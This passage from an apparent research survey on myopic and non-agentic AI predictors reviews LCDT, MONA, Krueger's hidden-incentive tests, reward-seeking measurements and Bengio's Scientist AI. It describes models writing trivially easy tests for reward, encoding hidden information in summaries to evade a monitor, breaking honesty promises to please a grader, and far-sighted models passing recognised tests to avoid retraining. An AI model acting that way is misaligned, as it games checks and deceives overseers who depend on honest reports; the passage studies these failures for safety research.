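| LCDT with a uniform prior | 0.30 | 0.45 |

All four have an expected Brier loss of 0.21 on the records, and more records of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. Such records wouldn't distinguish decision theories either. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce causal reasoning, but they note that a clever acausal oracle would give the same answers to the historical questions as a causal one.

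They also distinguish two goals an oracle might have. It could try to give the most accurate forecast it can now, or it could try to have been accurate once the event is over. An oracle with the second goal would use any later opportunity to make its earlier forecast come true. Historical data contains no such opportunities, so both kinds of oracle get the same score on it.

### Why the restriction might arise anyway

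Training can still favour one of several models that fit the data equally well. Rubi and Johannes think it may favour honest reporting, because that is simpler. Any oracle has to estimate the probability of each outcome. An honest reporter then states its estimate, while a score maximiser also works out which report would score best. On historical data, that extra step always gives back the original estimate, so it adds computation without improving the score.

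The difference would matter for a question with several fixed points. A score maximiser would choose the most extreme one, but an honest reporter could give any of them, so something else would have to determine its answer.

*Non-myopia stories* gives the usual reason to expect episodic myopia, which is that training doesn't reward a model for anything outside its episode. But training penalizes a far-sighted model only when the model gives up some of its present score for a later benefit, as it does with the stock answer in Example B. A far-sighted model that never faces such a trade-off in training, or always declines it, loses no score. Hubinger similarly said in the comments on Demski's essay that a full agent can still behave as if it were myopic.

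Rubi and Johannes think it is at least plausible that many training procedures produce myopia by default. But they don't know how to make myopia more likely, and current methods can't guarantee it or test for it.

How much simplicity favors the restriction probably depends on what the model already does. A model that only turns questions into estimates is restricted because it doesn't search for answers that serve a goal. If a model already does this kind of search, ignoring certain effects is an extra condition on it. Hubinger's earlier remark that far-sighted algorithms may be simpler than partial ones seems to apply to this second kind of model. The case for restriction by default is therefore stronger for a narrow forecaster than for a general model that has had a lot of reinforcement learning.

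### Selecting among learners

The situation changes when a learner's outputs affect its later data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests in which a learner could make its future task easier but wasn't supposed to. It calls an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist, and "revealed" if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training.

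Their first test is for per-question myopia in supervised learning. In each round the learner predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current round's expected loss and makes one of the next round's numbers trivial to predict, much as the stock answer does in Example B.

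The second test is for a reinforcement learner that gives no weight to later steps. It plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should defect every time, and the researchers count defection as success here.

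Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners in large populations often failed, even though each one's own training was as short-sighted as before. More frequent selection also made failure more likely.

The same thing could happen in Example B if developers trained many models and kept those with the lowest total loss. Some models might give stock answers by chance, and this selection would favour them even though no gradient had.

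The failures also occurred when selection took place after every step, so looking further ahead is only part of the explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer search also picks up a correlation between cooperating and doing well. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating on the previous step, so it tends to be doing well. A learner that switches to defection gets ahead for one step, then does worse because of its previous defection.

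They found the same effect in Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer search. A Q-learner that tends to repeat its last action mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for a reward of −0.5. With a particular starting point, it kept cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without that starting point, it always came to defect. Although it had no concept of a copy, the Q-learner that kept cooperating behaved rather like an evidential reasoner facing copies of itself.

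### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next step easier, another learner gets the benefit. In Example B, one model would lose 0.20 by giving the stock answer and another model would gain the 0.49, so the outer search would rank the first model lower.

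This worked in both tests. Far-sighted behaviour fell to nearly the level seen in ordinary learners, although the rate of cooperation still sometimes reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. All the Q-learning runs passed.

Context swapping didn't work in a more realistic simulation, in which 20 systems recommended news articles to their own sets of simulated users. The simulation assumed that seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and that users who liked what they saw came back more often. With an outer search, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so weaker systems would have looked harmless. Context swapping had no noticeable effect on the extra change. The researchers think this was because the groups of users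 had become so different that what suited one no longer suited another.

Swapping also relies on the learners competing with each other, which limits its use for large language models. If the same model runs in every environment, moving its copies around achieves nothing, because the same weights benefit whichever copy gains the advantage.

### Cutting the gradient within a text

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained the kind of model that stop-gradients in the attention layers would produce. A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) partly from hidden states, which are the internal results it computed at earlier tokens. Write θᵢ for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. Ordinary training adjusts the weights using

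Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j > i reward a computation at one position for helping at later ones. Wu and colleagues removed them and kept only

Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ.

They wanted to know why a model's hidden states contain information about tokens it hasn't reached yet. The model might be preparing for later positions even though this makes it somewhat worse at predicting the present one, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help now might also happen to be useful later, which they call breadcrumbs. Only pre-caching depends on the terms they removed.

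The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. A small model reads a series of numbers and occasionally has to multiply each of the last ten by a constant, take the sines, and output their sum. It does best if it computes each sine as the number arrives, even though it doesn't need the result yet. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the gradient-cut model's was 1.03. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26, so the gradient-cut model had learned very little.

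On ordinary English, by contrast, cutting the gradient raised the loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 only from 3.28 to 3.40. The same design with no access to earlier positions scored 5.33, so the model trained with the cut gradient kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Another model was trained to predict only the current token, using earlier hidden states from a frozen, normally trained model. Its loss was 3.26, which suggests that preparing for later tokens barely worsens the normally trained model's prediction of the current one.

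The restriction reduced performance more in larger models when Wu and colleagues tested it on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Even the largest of these is small by current standards, and the passages were only 64 tokens long.

This is evidence about myopia between positions in one text, and it shows that developers can train for it directly. It doesn't test per-question myopia. The training text was fixed, so a model's predictions couldn't change what it had to predict next, and neither version had anyone to manipulate.

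### How far ahead language models plan

Later research looks for planning inside models that had ordinary training. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts an internal representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model to produce that word later and also shapes the words before it to fit. This is a stricter standard than finding the future word in the hidden states.

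Researchers gave Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The largest usually got "an" right, and did worse when the researchers switched off the internal features that represented the coming noun. In rhyming couplets, the larger models had the rhyme available early and often used a different rhyme if the researchers inserted one, but they did little to prepare the rest of the line for it.

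The distance also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried a comparatively large amount about later tokens.

Planning a rhyme is compatible with per-question myopia, since both lines belong to one answer. Hanna and Ameisen attribute models' limited planning to ordinary pre-training, in which a model that predicts the wrong word still gets the correct one as its next input, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs creates more pressure to plan, because earlier mistakes then affect what the model writes next.

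### One-step optimisation with approval

The clearest attempt to train myopia into a reinforcement learner comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a project led by the same Farquhar who worked on path-specific objectives. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses each action for the sum of present and future rewards. A MONA agent chooses it for

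rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The foresight comes from the overseer, who must not base the judgement on what actually happens next. This is myopia between steps of one episode, with no weight on later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, using the same rewards for both:

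- A language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns reward for correct tests and for code that passes them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by tests it hadn't written.
- A model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. In the made-up data, nationality predicts the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow is right 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, where a monitor didn't catch it. The MONA model didn't, and did about as well as anyone could without that information.
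- In a simple grid, an agent should push one block into a hole, at which point a camera ends the episode. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent didn't.

In each case an early action makes a later reward easier to get, as the subanswer does in Example B. A MONA-trained model would give the honest subanswer there if the overseer preferred it, no matter how much easier the stock answer would make the next question.

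The source of the approval matters. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing approval by passing the summary to a frozen model and scoring the decision that model made. The trained model soon began hiding the nationality again, because the frozen model responded to the tone. A frozen model can't learn to cooperate with the trained model, but the trained model can still learn to influence it. In Example B, the same mistake would be to let the human read the subanswer, score the forecast of the human's choice, and count that score as approval. This would bring back the stock answer.

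MONA leaves the outcome channel open, because the agent still has an incentive to influence anything that affects its present reward, including the overseer. An oracle in Example A would still announce 0 if its score arrived within the same step. In the programming task, the model could cheat in a single step by writing code that looks up the expected results. The method also only removes an incentive, so a model with goals from another source could still pursue a plan over several steps.

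It also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't recognise as good. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues recommend against using it on current systems, and developed it for much more capable ones.

### Reward beyond the episode

Whether models trained by reinforcement learning care about reward in later episodes is harder to test, because a model first has to care about reward at all. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do care about reward. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the automated grader rewards a certain behaviour and the company's leaders prefer the opposite, and the other set implied the reverse. If the copy taught that the grader rewards the behaviour then shows it more than the other copy does,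 the model is responding to what it believes the grader rewards.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

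This is good evidence that the training made the model more responsive to reward. It doesn't show over what time horizon the model seeks reward, because breaking the promise earns reward within the same task. A model that seeks immediate reward and one that seeks reward for all its future copies would both break it. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use also deliberately covers both models that value reward for its own sake and models that seek it to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification, and the second kind isn't myopic.

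A model could move from one to the other without much change in behaviour, because both require understanding the grader and both score well in training. Models' growing responsiveness to graders is therefore a reason to test for longer horizons, though it doesn't show that they exist.

### Checking for myopia

A behavioural test can show that a model isn't myopic. If a model in Example B gives the stock answer whenever the human's choice will count toward its score, and the honest answer otherwise, it is taking the second question into account.

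Passing is harder to interpret, because the model may not have noticed the opportunity or may not have been able to use it. Krueger and colleagues therefore made their tests extremely simple, so that a learner that would act on the incentive would almost certainly find it. But a simple test is also easy to recognise as a test. Højmark and colleagues report that when a user's wishes conflicted with a grader's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. A far-sighted model has a reason to pass tests it recognises if it expects developers to retrain models that fail.

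Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs by training, which makes the test less conspicuous, and they suggest using the method for other traits. In Example A, a developer could train one copy of a model on documents describing a Brier score and another on documents describing log loss. A score maximiser would announce 0 in the first case and about 0.18 in the second, whereas the three restricted predictors would give the same forecast in both. For Example B, the documents could differ on whether the human's later choice counts toward the model's reward, and a model with per-question myopia would give the same subanswer either way. Højmark and colleagues first checked their method on models they had trained to have known aims. A test for myopia would need the same check, including on some models deliberately trained to be far-sighted.

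Even so, two copies that behave alike might not have believed the documents. To rule out a far-sighted model that is holding back, a developer would have to examine the model's internals and find out whether its representation of how people will react to its answers influences its choice of subanswer. Finding that representation wouldn't be enough, because any good predictor of people has one, and in Example B the model needs it to forecast the human's choice.

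*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied rhyming couplets in three families of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the end of the first line. Replacing that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models had the information at that point but weren't using it from there.

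A similar experiment for Example B would replace the model's internal estimate of how predictable the human will be and see whether the subanswer changes. If it changes, the model probably isn't myopic, though an honest answer might also depend on who is going to read it. If it doesn't, the developer may have replaced too little. In Gemma, replacing any one attention head (a component that carries information between positions) had no measurable effect, and replacing the three most likely heads together had almost none, but replacing five switched the rhyme 46% of the time.

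A clear result on one question might not carry over to others. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms for different planning tasks, apparently learning each one separately. They add that there are still few tools for tracing such mechanisms in large open models.

None of these experiments tests LCDT, because none trained a model specifically to ignore its influence on other agents' decisions. LCDT would also be even harder to verify. A developer would have to find where the model marks something as an agent, check that it still does so when it describes a person as a mechanism, and identify the prior it uses in place of its own decision.

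## Consequence-invariant training and the Scientist AI

Restrictions inside a trained model are hard to verify, so a group led by Yoshua Bengio proposes restricting the training process, where developers can inspect the code. Its design, the Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that may have complete information about its own influence, but training never rewards it for using that influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the plan without equations. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added formal definitions and a safety theorem.

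### The pipeline

The design has three stages. In the first, software rewrites the training data as statements that are either true or false, and labels each one as an observed fact or as somebody's claim. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of computations count as facts, and nearly everything else counts as a claim. If a web page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the software records only that the page made this claim in a certain year. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's organisation LawZero, that if the internet filled up with pages asserting that the Earth is flat, a predictor trained on labelled claims would learn more about the people who write such pages and needn't change its view of the Earth. The labels should also keep the predictor from picking up human goals by imitating human writing.

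In the second stage, developers train a network Q to answer queries of the form "how probable is y, given x?" Its target is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here Dₙ is the fixed set of n training records, and P₀ is the prior, which spreads probability over possible causal models of the world and gives more weight to shorter ones. Pₙ is the posterior, which reweights those models by how well they explain the records. The training loss is zero only when Q matches Pₙ exactly. A second network, the Explainer, generates intermediate statements that might help answer a query. When a record contains somebody's claim that X, the Explainer must include "X is true" as a possible cause of the claim. This trains Q to estimate whether statements are true, even in fields where almost all the data are claims.

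The third stage is the Scaffold, ordinary code that people can audit. It decides what to release, using the predictor Q as a guardrail. For each candidate answer, it queries Q for the probability of some specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of that harm by a set amount or more, where a probability p has log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). The same check can cover actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole, and the surrounding code compares these estimates with its thresholds.

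In Example A, suppose the specified harm is that the appeal fails. With no forecast, the chance of failure is 70%. Announcing 0 would raise it to 80%, a log-odds increase of 0.54, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold that answer. Announcing 0.4 would lower the chance of failure to 60%, so the guardrail would allow that answer.

### Knowing about influence without gaining from it

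The guardrail needs a predictor that accounts for the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore train Q on queries about interventions, such as the probability of y if the system announced q. For the hospital appeal, a good predictor would give y a probability of 0.2 + 0.5q if the system announced q, and 0.3 if it announced nothing.

An LCDT agent has to ignore this knowledge when it decides. The Scientist AI's predictor can use all of it, because it doesn't choose answers for their effects. It therefore has no burnt kites to explain and needs no prior over its own decisions. Unlike an LCDT oracle's answers, its answers also don't depend on whether the model labels the donors as agents.

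The restriction applies to learning, so the loss, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on the consequences of deploying a predictor's answers, whether observed or only predicted. When the appeal ends, the developers may add the result to the dataset for a later training run, but it can't affect the current one. In Example B, the stock answer loses its advantage because training compares both of the model's answers with a fixed target that human choices can't change.

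Later training runs reopen the channel slightly. If one version of the predictor makes people more predictable, the next version, trained on records of those people, has an easier task. Neither run rewards the first version for this, but an organisation that kept whichever design produced the best series of predictors would be running an outer search like the one Krueger and colleagues found to reward such influence. The ban on selecting for consequences would also have to cover the organisation's decisions between runs.

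Making the answers about interventions reliable is still an open problem, according to Fornasiere and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small, harmless cases in which a forecast changes an outcome, and including the results in the training data.

### Shuffling the future

Code with no explicit reward for consequences might still favour some consequences implicitly. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, consequence-invariance, using symmetries.

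Think of a possible world as a complete list of what is true, past and future. Let σ be a one-to-one relabelling of worlds that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. Swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of fair coins is an example. Write σy for the statement that y becomes under the relabelling. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every query. It then can't favour one future over another that the prior treats as its equal. If σQ is the predictor that gives the relabelled answers, a training objective J is consequence-invariant when J(Q) = J(σQ). A training process is consequence-invariant when a step from one predictor to another is exactly as likely as the step between their relabelled versions.

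The exact posterior has this property. Bengio and colleagues require it of the objective and the training process but not of the trained predictor, because an imperfect predictor will make some lopsided errors by accident.

They illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one unit left or right along a number line at each step. The chance that it moves right equals the forecast probability that it will, as long as that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor with a goal could steer the marker by choosing among them. To bring it to +5, the predictor would give "right" a high probability everywhere below +5, including at both +3 and −3, and a low probability everywhere above. But reflecting the line about 0 preserves the prior in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor must give "left" the same probability at −3 that it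 gives "right" at +3. It can't steer toward +5 from both positions, but it could still steer toward 0, because the reflection doesn't move 0.

The reflection test also misses a score maximiser's incentive. A predictor that forecasts 3/4 everywhere has an expected log loss of 0.56 per step, while one that forecasts 1/2 has 0.69, so rewarding accuracy on the resulting moves would favour the first. But forecasting 1/4 everywhere does just as well, so this reward treats left and right alike and passes the test. The informal ban on using consequences in training does exclude this reward. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the ban and the formal definition to future work, and they acknowledge that outsiders could hardly test for invariance by watching a model's behaviour. For the problems in Examples A and B, the informal ban seems to matter more than the formal definition.

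### The safety theorem

A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would have no aims of its own. Real training doesn't achieve an exact match, and the theorem is about the predictors that training might produce in the process.

The designers first name a harmful event H and a tolerance A. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than A compared with never answering anything, as judged by the posterior. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Two numbers matter:

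- R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when training starts, which is when the network's weights are random.
- C is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

If νₜ is the distribution of predictors after t steps of training, the theorem states that at every step

νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous fraction starts at R or less and training multiplies it by at most C, so it ends at C × R or less. The overall probability is an average over bands, so it can't exceed C × R. The proof also assumes that training never reaches predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000 (made-up figures), the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

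Nobody has measured R or C, so the theorem's value depends on the arguments that they are small. The argument about R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only by wrongly approving 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

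They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. But without independence, the figure can change greatly. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 mistakes, and 1% of predictors had it, the fraction would be 1%. A hidden goal would coordinate mistakes in this way. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues note that dangerous predictors could be far more common if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

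According to the argument about C, consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing toward dangerous predictors. It could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that the optimiser responds to.

The starting point matters because the theorem counts dangerous predictors at initialisation. A random network has no coherent goals, whereas one trained on ordinary text may already imitate people who have them. Bengio and colleagues therefore want to train the predictor from scratch rather than from an existing language model. They also suggest challenging the theorem's premises by searching for dangerous predictors in the bands where training tends to end up. Finding many would show that R isn't small, but a search that found none wouldn't establish that R is small. The low-loss bands matter most but are the hardest to sample, because random networks almost never predict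 well.

### Exclusions and objections

The theorem measures harm by the posterior's own estimates, so it offers no protection from dangers that the training data don't reveal. It also doesn't establish that the posterior is safe behind its guardrail. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that separately, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to something harmful. They exclude honest errors, deliberate misuse, adversarial queries, doctored data and agents built on top of the predictor. They also leave deployments with several interacting predictors for later, so the theorem doesn't settle what copies of the predictor might do together.

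Some of the objections they consider are fundamental. One is that training might produce an inner optimiser anyway. They reply that it would have to make coordinated errors to do harm, and that predictors that make such errors are rare. This claim of rarity is the theorem's premise again, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that R is small. Another objection is that a network may contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. They reply that the Explainer must put its reasoning into words, which the training loss checks for consistency, but they accept that this solves only part of the problem.

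In the comments under *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one reader objects that developers build predictors by fitting past observations, not by giving a ready-made agent the task of predicting. That is true of the Scientist AI, but many different models can fit the same observations. A reply to the objection summarises the argument that the model that best predicts the data will probably be a goal-seeker, because goal-seekers are more general than collections of rules. If so, dangerous predictors could be common among the most accurate ones, and R would be large there.

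*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay about the 2025 version, argues that an honest answer can be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might correctly describe a plan that involves building an AI agent. Consequence-invariance doesn't prevent this, so the guardrail would have to catch it. The essay also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting or making causal assumptions. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually precede their effects and that people mostly use causal language correctly. The dataset can also include other people's experiments. The essay's objection about efficiency is harder to answer, because a system that can't choose its own experiments may learn more slowly than its competitors.

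In a forum discussion that takes its title from the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter observed that a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody treats its ratings as moves. On this view, a predictor and an agent may differ only in name. The Scientist AI puts the step of treating outputs as actions in the Scaffold, where people can see it, so the objection applies mainly to claims about the safety of the whole system. The objection matters more now that Bengio hopes to build capable agents on the predictor. Wiblin mentioned this plan when introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, and he also mentioned critics' worries that the approach won't be as solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter.

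Experiments could settle some of this, but the 2026 paper reports none. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that LawZero was testing each component at increasing scale. In a later paper that discusses incidents from that summer, Lu and Bengio still described the Scientist AI in terms of design requirements.

### Who chooses when several answers would come true

The 2025 proposal treated any freedom that the training objective leaves in the predictor's answers as a danger, because a hidden agent could use it. Such freedom can arise when a question has an impossible premise, since any probability then satisfies the objective, or when answers are self-fulfilling. The proposal's remedies included rejecting contradictory questions and asking about a world that the answer can't affect.

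The 2026 version also allows questions about the real world. The predictor states what would happen after each possible announcement, and the Scaffold looks for a q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(announce q)),

where "do" marks an intervention. These are the fixed points of earlier sections. For the hospital appeal there is only one, 0.4. The bank-run question has three (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9), and the predictor's knowledge doesn't favour any of them. The Scaffold must choose by explicit rules that people have audited, and one permitted rule is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted harm. It would then announce 0.1 and probably save the bank.

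This is a decision about the world, but code makes it instead of a trained network, so people can at least inspect the rule and argue about it. But whoever writes the rule gains the influence that the predictor no longer has, and some questions have no obviously harmless answer. When no fixed point exists, the Scaffold may announce the number that comes closest. For Alice's promotion, which her boss grants only if the forecast is below 0.5, that number is 0.5, which is off by 50 percentage points.

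### Answering with a set

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will also read the answer. Announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct, although 0.8 is unstable, so a predictor that reports a single number has to choose one of these futures for her. Heitzig would remove that choice by reporting a set of probabilities, and objects to counterfactual questions because their premise is false once someone reads the answer.

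Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C, and let f(∅) be the chance if it declines to answer. An obvious requirement is that f(C) should lie in C. But {0.1} and {0.9} both meet it, which brings back the choice, and so does the useless answer "between 0 and 1". Heitzig therefore asks for more:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Readers may narrow the answer to any part of C and act on that part, and what happens will still lie in C. Every outcome in C could also result from some such narrowing, with silence counted as one. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set of this kind always exists, and the oracle reports that set. In simple cases, a computer can build it by starting with f(∅), adding the reactions to every subset of the outcomes found so far, and repeating.

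The smallest set can have gaps and omit self-fulfilling numbers. In one version of the founder's case, the chance of success without an answer is 0.4, and wide ranges unsettle people. The smallest set then covers everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It omits 0.8 and 0.9 because reactions that start from 0.4 never lead there. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling number runs from 0.1 to 0.9. Designers have to decide in advance which version to use.

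The result is simpler if the answer must be an interval and two conditions hold. First, the chance of the event must vary continuously with a single announced number and never fall as that number rises. Second, announcing an interval must lead to a chance within the range that announcing the individual numbers inside it would produce. The smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the chance with no forecast to the fixed point reached by announcing that chance, then the chance that results, and so on.

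Example A meets the first condition, and it also meets the second if donors respond to a point in the reported interval, such as the midpoint. With no forecast the chance is 0.3, and repeated announcements lead to the fixed point, 0.4. The oracle therefore reports "between 0.3 and 0.4". If donors respond to the midpoint, 0.35, the true chance becomes 0.375.

The reader gets an answer that stays true after publication, whichever number in the interval people act on. A counterfactual oracle's forecast of 0.3 doesn't have this property. The interval also gives some idea of how much the forecast affects the outcome, since one end is the chance with no forecast and the other is the chance at the fixed point, but the reader can't tell which end is which unless the oracle adds that.

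The reader also gets a wider interval than necessary. Once donors act on any number from 0.3 to 0.4, the chance is at least 0.35. The interval extends below 0.35 only because the rule counts silence as a possible response. An organiser who would hire another fundraiser if the chance were below 0.35 doesn't need to, but can't tell that from the interval. For Alice's promotion, the interval is 0 to 1, which is true but gives her no information.

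Heitzig suggests that the Scientist AI's Scaffold could use this rule to choose among fixed points, but notes that the Scaffold releases one answer rather than a set. The rule leaves the oracle no choice, but its answer can depend heavily on the estimated chance of the event if no forecast is made. In the bank-run case, an estimate of 0.59 gives an interval from 0.1 to 0.59, and an estimate of 0.61 gives one from 0.61 to 0.9. An error of two percentage points would therefore determine whether depositors read a reassurance or a warning, and nobody can observe the true value once the forecast is public.

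## What the restricted model can no longer do

Each restriction on a predictor has a drawback. Random erasure leaves few scored episodes, cutting the gradient within a text hurts larger models more than smaller ones, and MONA rules out strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. LCDT is probably the most limiting, because so much useful work consists of getting people to do things.

### Work that runs through other people

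*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* includes a problem in which an agent earns a point for choosing the action that a human wants. If a program compares the agent's action with the wanted one, LCDT cuts nothing and the agent chooses correctly. If the human sees the action and then awards the point, LCDT cuts the arrow from the action to the human. With two possible actions and an even prior over them, the agent then expects half a point from either, so it has no reason to choose the one the human wants, even if it knows which one that is.

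Shimi and Hubinger concede that such an agent can't even ask a human to open a door. It could produce the words, but it doesn't expect them to change the chance that the door opens, so asking looks like wasted effort. Forcing the lock still looks worthwhile, because a lock isn't an agent. The restriction can therefore push an agent away from cooperative methods and toward ones that bypass people.

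Rewards have the same problem. Holtman considered a standard reinforcement learning setup where a person in the environment gives the reward, and concluded that an LCDT agent would rate a random policy as good as any other. The agent might do well if the reward came from a sensor. Many developers use a reward model trained to predict human ratings, which falls between these two cases. An LCDT agent doesn't respond to the reward model's scores if it labels the model as an agent, and otherwise has the usual incentive to exploit the model's flaws.

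Collman objects that an LCDT agent will accept any harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere. This also limits what the agent can do. Suppose an LCDT agent works for the hospital in Example A and values both the appeal's success and a small saving on electricity. It would cut the power to the organisers' office because it assumes that they will go on phoning donors as before.

### Work that runs through the agent's later self

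Byrnes argued that an LCDT agent either expects to do nothing later, and so never starts a long task, or expects to carry on, and so plans much as other agents do. A prior in between doesn't help much. Suppose a project has three steps, the first loses the agent 1 point, and finishing all three earns it 10. If the prior gives each later step an independent probability m of being taken, the agent takes the first step when 10m² is more than 1, or when m is above about 0.32. That threshold is the same whether the project is a useful repair job or a paperclip factory. Shimi and Hubinger suggest that anyone who wants to rule out long-term plans should first work out which priors support them.

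Step-by-step reasoning is harder to restore under LCDT than step-by-step building. Unlike a half-built factory, a written thought helps only by changing what the model later decides to write. If each step of reasoning counts as a decision, an LCDT model assumes that its current step can't affect later ones, so it has no reason to write the first thought, whatever its prior over the later steps. Designers could count the whole chain of reasoning as one decision, but the model could then plan as far ahead as it liked within the chain.

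The loss could be severe on long tasks. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) examines language-model agents that choose each step by how good it looks at the time. These agents commit early to choices they can't undo, and their results can be arbitrarily worse than the best available. Considering more candidate steps doesn't solve this, but looking even one step ahead avoids some mistakes that every purely step-by-step strategy makes. An LCDT agent that expects to do nothing later would choose in much the same way, although the agents in the paper don't use LCDT.

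### Imitation as a way around the losses

Hubinger's main defence is to give the agent a different job, imitating HCH. An LCDT agent with this job gains only by matching its next output to the one HCH would give, which it can do without influencing anyone else. It doesn't need a person's approval, and it has no other gain to pursue by harming a bystander. It also won't delete itself to free up disk space unless HCH would.

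The agent regains the lost abilities by imitating HCH, which has them. If HCH would ask somebody to open the door, the agent writes that request because it matches HCH's output. If HCH is partway through a five-year plan, the agent writes the next step. Shimi noted that the agent may have to work out how HCH's choices serve HCH's long-term goals, but only to predict what HCH would do next.

Ordinary imitation learning, which trains a model to copy recorded human behaviour, would have many of the same safety benefits. *Conditioning Predictive Models* objects that there is no reason to expect such a model to become more capable than the people it copied. A predictor can also answer questions about people who don't exist, such as a larger and better organised research group. HCH is an imaginary process of this kind.

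### Whether the imitated process is safe

Hubinger expects HCH to be honest. Shimi is less sure, but adds that even if HCH were deceptive, an LCDT agent would have no reason of its own to hide how it simulated HCH, so developers might find the deception more easily. Holtman worries that small errors in the model of a human could grow as they pass up the tree of simulated people. Collman thinks this might be tolerable if the model accurately estimates its own reliability, because uncertainty would then build up instead of confident mistakes.

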